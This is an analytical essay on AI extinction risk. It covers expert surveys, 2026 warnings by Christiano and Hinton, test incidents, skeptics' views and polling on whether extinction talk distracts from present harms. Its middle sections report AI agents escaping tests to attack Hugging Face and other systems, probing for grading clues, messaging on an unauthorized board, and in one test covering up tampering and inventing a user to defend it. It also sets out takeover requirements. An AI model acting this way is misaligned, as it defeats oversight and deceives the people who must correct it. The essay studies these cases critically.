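Price argues that the burden of proof should fall on whichever side risks the worse error, and illustrates this with two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room that sends home a patient with a heart attack makes a much worse mistake than one that tests a healthy person, so doctors accept many false alarms. Criminal courts most want to avoid convicting innocent people, so they accept that some guilty people will go free. By this reasoning, people who want to dismiss the danger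 of AI need a much stronger case than people who want to investigate it, because wrongly dismissing a real threat to humanity would do far more harm than investigating a false one.

Price's historical example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that supplied its booster rockets warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. NASA officials objected, the company's managers overruled the engineers, and seven people died. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

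Price suggests using the accident rate of commercial aviation as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. Airlines operate about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one for every 10 million flights. If a 1 percent chance of extinction equals 80 million expected deaths, a one in 10 million chance equals 800. That is about as many as die when two or three large airliners crash, and governments investigate such crashes.

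The aviation figure is hard to apply to AI because nobody knows what corresponds to one flight. It could be a year of AI development, a new model or the technology's entire future. A limit of one in 10 million per year would allow a total risk of about one in 100,000 over a century, which is 100 times the risk allowed if the same limit covered the technology's entire future.

A common objection is that this reasoning could justify almost anything. Philosophers call the problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger persuades a victim to hand over a wallet by promising an astronomically large reward. However little the victim believes the promise, the mugger can raise the reward until the expected gain exceeds the wallet's value. Someone could claim that a harmless gadget has a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing a quadrillion future lives. The expected loss would be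 1,000 lives, which would seem to justify banning the gadget.

Price calls the objection reasonable and gives two replies. The first is that decision-makers should rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern, which a mugger lacks. The second is that the claimed probabilities for AI are very far from tiny. But a mugger could also claim a 5 percent chance, so the second reply works only if the claimed probabilities mean something, which many critics deny.

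Price's principle is more convincing as a rule about what to investigate than as a rule about what to do. Investigation takes few resources, and it can show that a danger is smaller than people feared. The case for a measure with serious drawbacks depends much more on the actual probability. Suppose a measure cuts the risk of extinction by a tenth. If the risk was 1 percent, the measure saves an expected eight million lives, but if the risk was one in 10 million, it saves 80. Only the first result could justify a long delay in useful medicines.

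Critics also object that nobody has objective probabilities for an AI catastrophe. Price answers that the *Challenger* engineers had no large trials to draw on either, and that risk managers must often rely on experts' imprecise and disputed estimates. But those engineers had designed the part they were worried about and had data on it, while Price acknowledges that nobody has yet built the kind of AI that most of the warnings concern.

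### What AI researchers expect

The most widely quoted estimates come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey by the research group AI Impacts. In fall 2023, the team questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in the previous year at six leading AI venues. Because wording can change answers, they randomly assigned respondents different versions of many questions.

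One version of the question asked how likely AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median of the 1,321 answers was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large figures. Depending on the version, 37.8 to 51.4 percent of respondents gave such an outcome at least a 10 percent chance.

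The version that asked only about disasters caused by human inability to control advanced AI had the highest median answer, 10 percent. The medians are inconsistent, because a disaster with one particular cause cannot be more likely than a disaster with any cause. Different people answered each version, so no respondent contradicted themselves. But the groups were random, so the wording probably explains most of the difference. Mentioning loss of control may have made a vague danger easier to imagine. The survey therefore has a framing effect of its own, and a single figure such as 5 percent looks more precise than it is.

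Wording had an even larger effect on questions about timing. Researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question asked about every occupation instead of every task, the 50 percent date moved to 2116, although the two questions are nearly the same.

Worried researchers may also have been more willing to answer, since about 15 percent of the researchers the survey reached took part. In the lowest result, 37.8 percent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 percent. If every researcher who ignored the invitation would have given a lower chance, the share among all the researchers reached would be about 6 percent. That assumption is extreme, but even then more than a thousand published AI researchers would have given a chance of at least 10 percent.

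Such figures can depend heavily on who is asked. Before an event about existential risk at Harvard University, audience members answered a question adapted from the survey, and their mean estimate was 50.5 percent. They had chosen to attend an event on that subject, so their answers are weak evidence of what researchers or the public think.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discusses the survey in the context of effective altruism, which critics consider preoccupied with speculative dangers. Katja Grace, who has led four rounds of the survey since 2016, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimate how robust the method is because they misunderstand it. Of the respondents, 68.3 percent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Yet nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome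 such as extinction, so a researcher can be hopeful about AI and still think precautions are essential.

Expertise in building AI is also different from expertise in forecasting it, as Grace and colleagues warn. Respondents expected AI to take about 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Less than three years later, OpenAI published a solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). This is good evidence that researchers underestimated the speed of progress, but weaker evidence that they underestimated the danger, because a system can be very good at mathematics without being hard to control.

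Some researchers may not know the arguments they are rating. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, have had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. But people already worried about AI have the most reason to study these ideas, so those who know them well are not a neutral comparison group.

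Concern has also reached people outside AI research. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners, and most of them put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they found acceptable. This doesn't mean that most of them think a catastrophe is likely. Someone who thinks the risk is one in 10,000 and would accept only one in 100,000 is counted in that majority, along with someone who puts it at 30 percent. The Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 pause letter, supported the survey.

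### Christiano and Hinton in November 2026

The warnings have become more specific since that survey. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave three lectures in Toronto in a series organized by Geoffrey Hinton. He said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots" on Earth as humans do now, and that even a president could not stop them. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but he would consider a takeover terrible even if nobody did, because humans would no longer govern themselves. He put the chance of takeover at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

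On a podcast published a week later, Christiano said the risk over the next year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and significantly above 10 percent if developers raced ahead without precautions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, adds that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen and not for the board.

Hinton relied less on numbers in Toronto. He said that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. He compared people supervising such a system to a five-year-old supervising a tough adult. Ball recounts that in September Hinton had told the BBC program *Newsnight* that an estimate by a colleague, Evan Hubinger, was "not unreasonable." Hubinger leads work at Anthropic on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people want.

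| Source | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, fall 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No limit | 5% (median) |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | More than 10% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | One year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Christiano, if development runs at full speed | AI takeover | Three years | About 50% |

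News reports often present these figures as though they measured the same thing, but a takeover that leaves people alive would count in some rows and not in others. Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, assumes the experts are sincere but objects that their estimates are subjective and cover arbitrary periods. This objection is correct and is a reason to treat the percentages as rough statements of concern, but it does not show that the true probability is low.

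Readers can examine Christiano's and Hinton's reasons separately from their numbers. Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) explains their worry that such training rewards a system for getting high ratings, whether or not it helps people. If deceiving the rater earns high ratings, training can strengthen deception. More capable systems will find more ways to deceive, while people become less able to check the systems' work.

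Some direct evidence supports the first part of this argument. Christiano described a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which an agent (an AI system that carries out a task over many steps) tampered with public software. When a human stood in the way, the agent covered up what it had done and invented another user to argue that the change was reasonable. The last part of the argument is a prediction. Christiano also cites hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month, but these are evidence of the systems' capability and don't show what they would do with more power.

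### Break-ins during tests in the summer of 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face in July made the danger seem more real than any survey had. OpenAI had been testing its agents on computer security tasks when they escaped. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days. Earlier accounts had mentioned only one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had also exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorized.

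The same month, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during tests that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) recount in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that other experiments led to attacks on government websites in Australia and the United States. They cite a report that the companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which experiments went wrong.

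Much of the evidence points to careless testing. Months before the July attack, two OpenAI employees told executives that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly so the models could come out on time, according to a *New York Times* report reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026).

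Poor security explains how these incidents could happen, but not why the models behaved as they did. Anthropic at first described its incidents more as operational failures than as alignment failures. Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that after finding a fourth incident in September, the company put more weight on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. MacCarthy and Beier, who regard the extinction debate as a distraction, agree that OpenAI's models behaved in misaligned ways. They also accept that a sufficiently powerful model might escape from the best test environment anyone can now build.

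Nobody told the agents to attack these targets, so the incidents were not cases of misuse, but a criminal could direct a similar system at a chosen victim. By mid-November, more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent.

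That steady share is less reassuring than it may sound, because the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled along with the total. At 1.4 percent, attackers have used about 1,400 of 100,000 vulnerabilities, while fewer than 50,000 in 2025 would mean fewer than 700. However, the flaws existed before anyone recorded them, and defenders can fix those that AI helps them find, which could make software safer. The figures support worry about ordinary cybercrime, but they have little bearing on whether AI could kill everyone.

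### The skeptics' case

Yann LeCun has "zero concerns" about the incidents and calls them "totally preventable." In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he says that the agents did what people had asked them to do and that OpenAI's test environments were leaky and badly designed. The record supports him on the test environments. But his claim about the agents helps the people he is criticizing. OpenAI had asked the agents to do well on a test, not to attack another company, and following instructions in a way the system's owners never intended is a standard example of the alignment problem.

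Ball argues that the warnings should be answered by challenging their framing rather than their probabilities. He is dismayed that journalists have asked so little about where the estimates come from, and thinks they assume that the people who build AI know best. He has good reason to ask, since the survey answers are uncertain and the many percentages are defined differently. But a government that rejected every estimate from inside the industry would still have to decide how likely a catastrophe is, and distrust of the industry is not evidence that the likelihood is close to zero.

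The dispute over framing also affects how people describe the incidents. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote a widely read account in which secret "AI civilizations" arose inside OpenAI and one took over part of the company. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, reports that the neuroscientist Anil Seth called it "dangerously misleading" while agreeing that companies must greatly improve their tests. A reader told about a civilization will imagine loyalty and ambition, which a log of messages between agents cannot establish. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* makes the opposite complaint, that few people seemed ready to face what the attack implied. The article, whose writer is engaged to an Anthropic employee, notes that safety experts thought OpenAI's models had reached a "critical" level of computer security ability.

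The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case against the warnings of catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to change society a great deal but to remain a tool that people can control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They think utopian and catastrophic predictions are both mistaken to treat AI as something like a separate species.

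Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject after the break-ins. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they admit that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are still developing and testing a model, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also admit that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields, such as computer security, because its abilities are so uneven.

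They still regard the incidents mainly as a security story. They argue that companies should put any extra effort into control before alignment, where control means limiting what agents can do, whatever their aims. Known methods of control would have prevented the July attack, though they accept that controlling more capable agents will take more research. They also think governments should make companies liable for what their agents do and should prepare for specific dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, without assuming that every rogue agent leads to catastrophe.

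Their main reason for optimism is what they call the continuity hypothesis, the idea that dangerous behavior appears gradually, so people notice it and respond while the harm is still small. They think the summer's events support it. The agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done, yet the public reacted fiercely.

That is a fair reading of one summer's events, but their own correction weakens it. If companies knew how to prevent the attack and did not bother, then early warnings protect people only when someone acts on them. OpenAI's executives received a warning before any break-in and continued testing.

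### From a break-in to a takeover

According to MacCarthy and Beier, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that the July incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover." One way to examine that impression is to compare what happened with what a takeover would require.

| What a takeover would require | What happened in summer 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend | Agents looked for answers and clues about grading instead of solving the tasks |
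| They get past the limits people set | They did, though the limits were weak |
| They work together in large numbers | More than a thousand exchanged messages |
| They avoid detection for long enough to matter | OpenAI reportedly took nearly a week to realize it was responsible, but the agents left clear traces |
| They defeat a determined attempt to stop them | No incident came close to this |
| They keep control permanently | No evidence |

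Cotra is right that several requirements that used to be hypothetical now have real examples. But the number of rows with examples is a poor guide to how close a takeover is, because the last two requirements are probably the hardest to meet. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone had given the first three requirements a combined chance of 50 percent, and the remaining three a 5 percent chance if the first three were met, for a takeover estimate of 2.5 percent. If the summer's incidents made the first three certain and revealed nothing about the others, the estimate should rise to 5 percent. That increase is large enough to matter under Price's principle, but the new estimate depends almost entirely on the 5 percent figure for the remaining three, which the incidents did not test.

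The table also describes a takeover, which would lead to extinction only if the system in control killed everyone or let everyone die. Christiano thinks many deaths are reasonably likely after a takeover, partly because people might be unable to keep their environment habitable. None of the break-ins tested that claim, because the agents were trying to pass an evaluation.

The people closest to the problem disagree especially about the fourth row. Cotra was not sure that another clear warning would come before it was too late. The practitioners whom Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed disagreed about whether a loss of control would be visible before it mattered, and about what form it would take. Kapoor and Narayanan's optimism depends on whether a loss of control would be visible in time.

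Evidence from the next few years could change these estimates even if no catastrophe occurs. If companies adopted the known controls and the break-ins stopped as agents became more capable, Kapoor and Narayanan's view would be more plausible. Christiano's view would gain support if agents escaped from carefully run tests, or if investigators found that some had been working undetected for months. Outsiders would see this evidence only if companies disclosed their failures, including those that harmed nobody outside the company.

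## Whether talk of extinction draws concern away from present harms

Critics have long argued that warnings of extinction, even accurate ones, can do damage by drawing attention away from present harms. An early example is the 2023 *Nature* editorial that Price answered, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. Lennard (2026) made the same complaint in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown. Lennard argues that, whatever the executives believe, their warnings conveniently spare them from dealing with the damage AI is already doing. Lennard also finds the timing suspicious, because the warnings came as opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines.

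A company may try to distract from other problems by warning of extinction, and fail, so its motive and the effect of its warnings need separate evidence. The distraction hypothesis is about the effect. It assumes that attention is limited, so more attention to extinction means less for some other problem. This is true of newspaper front pages and committee schedules, which have room for only so many stories or hearings, but much less obviously true of a person's worries. Someone who reads that AI could escape human control may become more willing to believe that it could also put people out of work.

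Lists of alarming headlines, such as the one in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, can't show that other harms lost attention. Data centers, Lennard's own example, do not appear to have lost it so far. A month after the warnings, they were prominent in major political races, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

### Testing the hypothesis with headlines

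The best evidence about individuals comes from Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024, having preregistered their hypotheses. One group read five headlines, with opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about immediate risks, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences between the groups would reflect the headlines' subject and not their tone.

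Participants then rated existential risks, benefits, and immediate risks such as bias, misinformation and job loss. They gave up to three kinds of rating:

- **Capability:** how likely AI is to cause the problem or be capable of causing it.
- **Likelihood:** how likely the outcome is within ten years.
- **Impact:** how significant the outcome would be if it happened.

The first study, in February, had 3,000 American participants and measured only capability. Hoes and Gilardi then realized that this question might mix up likelihood and impact, so in the second study, in May, they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons about each separately. The third study, in June, used all three ratings with 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one study.

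The table shows how the extinction headlines changed average ratings compared with the control group. It gives the researchers' adjusted p-values because, with 69 preregistered hypotheses, some results would look significant by chance.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks, capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Existential risks, capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
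| Existential risks, capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks, capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Immediate risks, capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Immediate risks, capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate risks, likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Immediate risks, likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate risks, impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
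| Immediate risks, impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, but did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harms. Ratings of immediate risks rose in six of the seven cases, although only the increase in the first study was clearly more than chance.

The single decrease is the only result here that favors the distraction hypothesis, and its p-value was just above 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. It did not reappear in the third study, whose figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. Averaging the two results gives a fall of about 0.15 points on the ten-point scale, too small to distinguish from no change. Half of the second study's participants were British, so a difference between the two countries might partly explain why the results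 differ. Hoes and Gilardi fairly conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, but a very small effect on how seriously people take present harms remains possible.

Participants in the third study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally. Taken literally, this is strange, since human extinction would also end every job. Perhaps participants gave a high score to anything that sounded very bad. If so, the impact scale would be poor at detecting a change in priorities.

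The experiments also left out the scarcity that the distraction hypothesis depends on. Participants could give every danger the highest rating. Forcing them to rank the dangers would be a stricter test, and the first two studies included rankings, but the published test of distraction relies on the three separate ratings. In a newspaper, a story about extinction may also replace one about biased hiring software and leave readers unaware of the bias. The control group read no headlines, so comparing it with the group that read about extinction doesn't capture this effect. The fairest comparison is between the group that read about extinction and the group that read about immediate risks.

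People also read news over months, while these participants read five headlines in one sitting. Repetition might gradually change what readers think of when they hear "AI." The results are therefore strong evidence against the idea that hearing about extinction makes a person dismiss present harms, but weaker evidence against the idea that a long campaign changes which harms come to mind.

### Which warnings people would act on

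A message test from October 2025 did force people to choose between warnings about AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 Americans to learn which warnings would best move them to act, for example by writing to a representative or signing a petition. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and the least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

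Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children, and existential risk came last. The three messages about children also performed the most evenly. Trippenbach and colleagues explain the low ranking of existential risk by saying that people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unconnected to their own experience. The test didn't measure any of these tendencies directly, so it supports the ranking much better than the explanations.

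In the paper's detailed results, existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The abstract therefore slightly overstates the result by describing it as the weakest theme across all groups. The method also measures only relative appeal, so a message could persuade many people and still come last. And a compelling message may not lead to action. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own prospects with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

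The test suggests that extinction competes only weakly with present harms for people's concern, since those who had to choose favored the more immediate dangers. Trippenbach and colleagues found a similar pattern in internet searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the 2023 statement and the British summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when news of suicides linked to chatbots became prominent. Years of warnings about extinction evidently did not stop the public from noticing a present harm.

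But the researchers did not test whether a message about extinction weakens a later message about jobs, which is what the hypothesis predicts. They also ran the test 11 months before the warnings of September 2026. They believe the existential risk is real, but they want campaigners to talk about jobs and children because this could create public demand for rules that also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

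### The polls of fall 2026

Pollsters surveyed the public again soon after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay. The table compares three national polls of American adults. The first is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The second, by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, appears in Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, and in Fortune. The third is a Politico poll of more than 2,000 people, reported by Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. Quinnipiac's jobs figure comes from an earlier poll, in a trend table from the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026).

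| Poll | Survival or control | Jobs | Rules or pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, released September 30 | 73% very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 70% expected fewer job opportunities (March 2026) | 86% support independent safety standards for AI companies, even if these slow development |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | About 80% say keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important government priority | About 80% say the same about protecting workers | 64% say AI is developing too fast |
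| Politico, September | About two-thirds see at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | — | 48% agree that development should pause |

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on September 18, found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow development but not stop it. They were optimistic about scientific advances and concerned that AI might take jobs.

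The AP-NORC poll is the most useful of these for the distraction hypothesis because it asked the same people about loss of control and about workers. At the height of the warnings, the two concerns were about equally common. According to Fortune, most adults also thought limiting environmental harm should be a high priority, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. But these respondents, like Hoes and Gilardi's participants, could rate every issue as important.

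Quinnipiac did ask people to choose between two dangers. Fifty-two percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about AI agents causing harm on their own. This shows that talk of rogue AI had not displaced concern about misuse. It is weaker evidence about present harms, since someone worried about misuse could be thinking of fraud or of a future biological weapon.

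Support for rules was very broad but depended on the options offered. In the Politico poll, 48 percent agreed that AI was advanced enough to justify a pause. Quinnipiac offered four options about pace, and only 30 percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47 percent preferred to slow down. Some people who accept a pause when the main alternative is carrying on would probably choose a slowdown if it were offered.

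The public took the warnings seriously but had little confidence in the people giving them. Quinnipiac found that 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, while only 26 percent in the Politico poll thought those leaders were warning of extinction as a marketing stunt. People may distrust an executive's judgment and still believe the executive is sincerely afraid.

People can also fear extinction without making it a priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June 2026. Twenty-seven percent thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters polled, did not name AI. Voters could name only two issues, so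 choosing AI meant leaving out another concern, but few of those who thought extinction likely made that choice. The poll was taken before the July break-ins and the September warnings, so its figures may have changed since.

### Which comparisons over time are sound

Comparing these polls reveals almost nothing about how much opinion changed between June and September, because the questions and the populations differed. In June, 27 percent of registered voters thought extinction likely. In September, two-thirds of all adults saw at least a moderate chance of it, which is a lower bar than "likely." Polls about jobs are also hard to compare. YouGov (2026) found in February that 63 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and Quinnipiac got 70 percent for a similar question a month later. YouGov's figure had hardly changed since September 2025, so the seven-point difference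 probably comes from the pollsters' wording and methods.

Our World in Data's *Data update* notes that comparable long-term data on attitudes to AI is rare, because most surveys cover only one point in time. One exception is YouGov's repeated question about how concerned people are that AI will bring about "the end of the human race on Earth." The first figure below comes from a YouGov poll of 20,810 adults, and the others from much smaller ones, reported by YouGov (2023), MarketingProfs and YouGov (2025).

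| When YouGov asked | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

Concern was already at 46 percent a month before the Center for AI Safety published its statement, and it had fallen to 36 percent by the end of 2024. That statement, the most famous warning of extinction, evidently produced no lasting rise in public fear. Small changes in the table mean little, since the June 2025 poll alone had a margin of error of about 4 points, but a ten-point fall is too large to be only sampling error.

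These polls also allow a rough test of whether fear of extinction and fear about work move in opposite directions. YouGov asked American workers whether they were concerned that they would lose their job or some of their hours because of AI. The share who were concerned was 35 percent in July 2023 and March 2024, 34 percent in August 2024 and 35 percent in June 2025. If the two fears competed, worry about work should have risen as fear of extinction faded, then fallen as it returned, but it barely changed. Sampling error could hide a very small effect.

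Concern about other present harms rose along with concern about extinction. Between March and June 2025, concern about the end of the human race rose by six points, while the share of people very concerned about deepfakes rose from 58 to 63 percent. Concerns about dependence on technology, human creativity and face-to-face contact each rose by five points. In one series, the share of workers expecting AI to reduce jobs in their own industry fell from 48 percent in August 2024 to 31 percent in June 2025, as the distraction hypothesis predicts. This is unlikely to reflect a general loss of concern about work, because the share of people expecting fewer job opportunities in Quinnipiac's polls rose from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in March 2026.

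The Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans the same question about AI in daily life every year since 2021. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023 and has since stayed between 50 and 52 percent. So concern about AI in daily life remained high while fear of extinction fell and then partly recovered.

Quinnipiac's March and September polls are the closest thing to a comparison of opinion before and after the September warnings. In September, 53 percent thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. If the warnings had drawn people's concern away from daily life, that figure should have fallen. This is weak evidence, because the July break-ins and many other events happened between the two polls, and the question did not mention particular harms such as discrimination or fraud.

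YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that concern about extinction rose among liberals from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in September 2026, while it barely changed among conservatives, going from 45 to 44 percent. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar political divide on a broader question, with 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans calling AI's risks very serious.

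Under the distraction hypothesis, liberals, whose fear of extinction has grown, should now care less about other harms. The AP-NORC poll shows no sign of this. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to want the government to limit AI's environmental harm, and about as likely to want it to protect workers. But liberals and Democrats are not identical groups, and Democrats may have cared even more about the environment before. A better test would follow the same people for several years to see whether those who become more afraid of extinction become less concerned about other harms.

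### Newspapers and legislatures

Critics could still be right that talk of extinction draws institutions' attention away from present harms, even if individuals remain concerned about them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against a simple version of the hypothesis among individuals, but it leaves open the effects on institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented social, economic and environmental harms less visible.

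Institutions may matter more than public opinion here, since officials and industry tend to settle issues that few voters care about. Talk of extinction could distract an official with little time from present harms, even though it does not distract the public. Similarly, a foundation with a fixed budget may fund research on controlling future systems instead of research on biased algorithms.

Research on news coverage has mostly described its content. Anthis and colleagues cite a study by Fast and Horvitz of 30 years of AI coverage in *The New York Times*, which found growing concern about losing control of AI as well as hope for benefits in areas such as healthcare. Hoes and Gilardi cite research on British headlines to show that alarmist coverage often takes up existential themes. To measure whether stories about extinction displace stories about present harms, researchers would also have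 to estimate what newspapers would have printed without the extinction stories.

Researchers could count stories about present harms before and after a prominent warning, but this could produce a false result if Lennard is right about the timing. In a hypothetical example, a newspaper normally runs 10 stories a week about data centers, and a local dispute raises this to 25. An AI executive then warns of extinction, and the following week the number returns to 10. The warning would appear to have caused the loss of 15 stories, although the dispute might have faded anyway. Researchers could reduce this problem by studying warnings whose dates the companies did not choose, such as those made in a public lecture or a scientific report.

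Testing the distraction hypothesis also requires knowing which stories extinction coverage replaces. An article about extinction supports the hypothesis if it replaces one about facial recognition, but one that replaces a story about a tennis tournament adds to coverage of AI without reducing coverage of its present harms. Print front pages would probably show more displacement than websites, which can add an article without removing another.

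In legislatures, researchers should look at hearing days, staff time and votes, which are harder to increase than the number of bills. A legislator can introduce a bill on deepfakes and another on catastrophic risk in the same morning, so bill counts may reveal little. A good study would track individual committees for several years to see whether hearings on catastrophe took time from hearings on fraud and discrimination or from subjects unrelated to AI. It would also have to account for the opposite effect, in which a committee first takes up AI because of alarm about extinction and then holds hearings on present harms as a result.

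Arvind Narayanan, a skeptic who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, used to accept the argument that warnings of extinction distract from present harms, but has since said publicly that he was wrong. In his view, the warnings have distracted neither individuals nor the groups that influence policy. He says that since Biden's 2023 order on AI, campaigners for AI safety and campaigners for AI ethics have often benefited from each other's work, though they are generally unwilling to cooperate. His change of mind is notable because he still doubts the warnings themselves, but it rests on his observation of policy rather than a count of hearings or laws.

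Most of this evidence also concerns only the existential-threat frame. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines were about catastrophe, not competition with China, and the national-security frame may affect present harms differently. A legislator who believes that regulation would let China take the lead could remain as concerned about discrimination as before and still vote against a rule to prevent it. Surveys would find no drop in concern, even though the frame had changed the vote.

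## How the race with China is used to argue for and against rules

The belief most likely to change a vote in this way is that a country must not slow or restrict its AI development, because a rival would overtake it. Senator Ted Cruz made this race argument in 2025 when he announced a hearing on "Winning the AI Race," saying the way to beat China was to innovate faster, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations." Gilad Abiri, a law professor who quotes the remark in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice," in which a country gives up safety rules now in the hope of a lead that will protect it later.

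### Four premises

The race argument has four premises:

1. AI decides which countries are powerful.
2. A country that gets ahead can stay ahead.
3. Rules slow down the country that adopts them.
4. The rival will not slow down, whatever the country does.

The argument that a country should avoid rules in order to win the AI race depends on four assumptions. AI must matter a good deal to national power, or the country could live with second place. A lead must last, or racing would gain the country only a few months. Rules must cause delay, or the country could adopt them and still win. The rival must be unwilling to slow down, or an agreement could replace the race.

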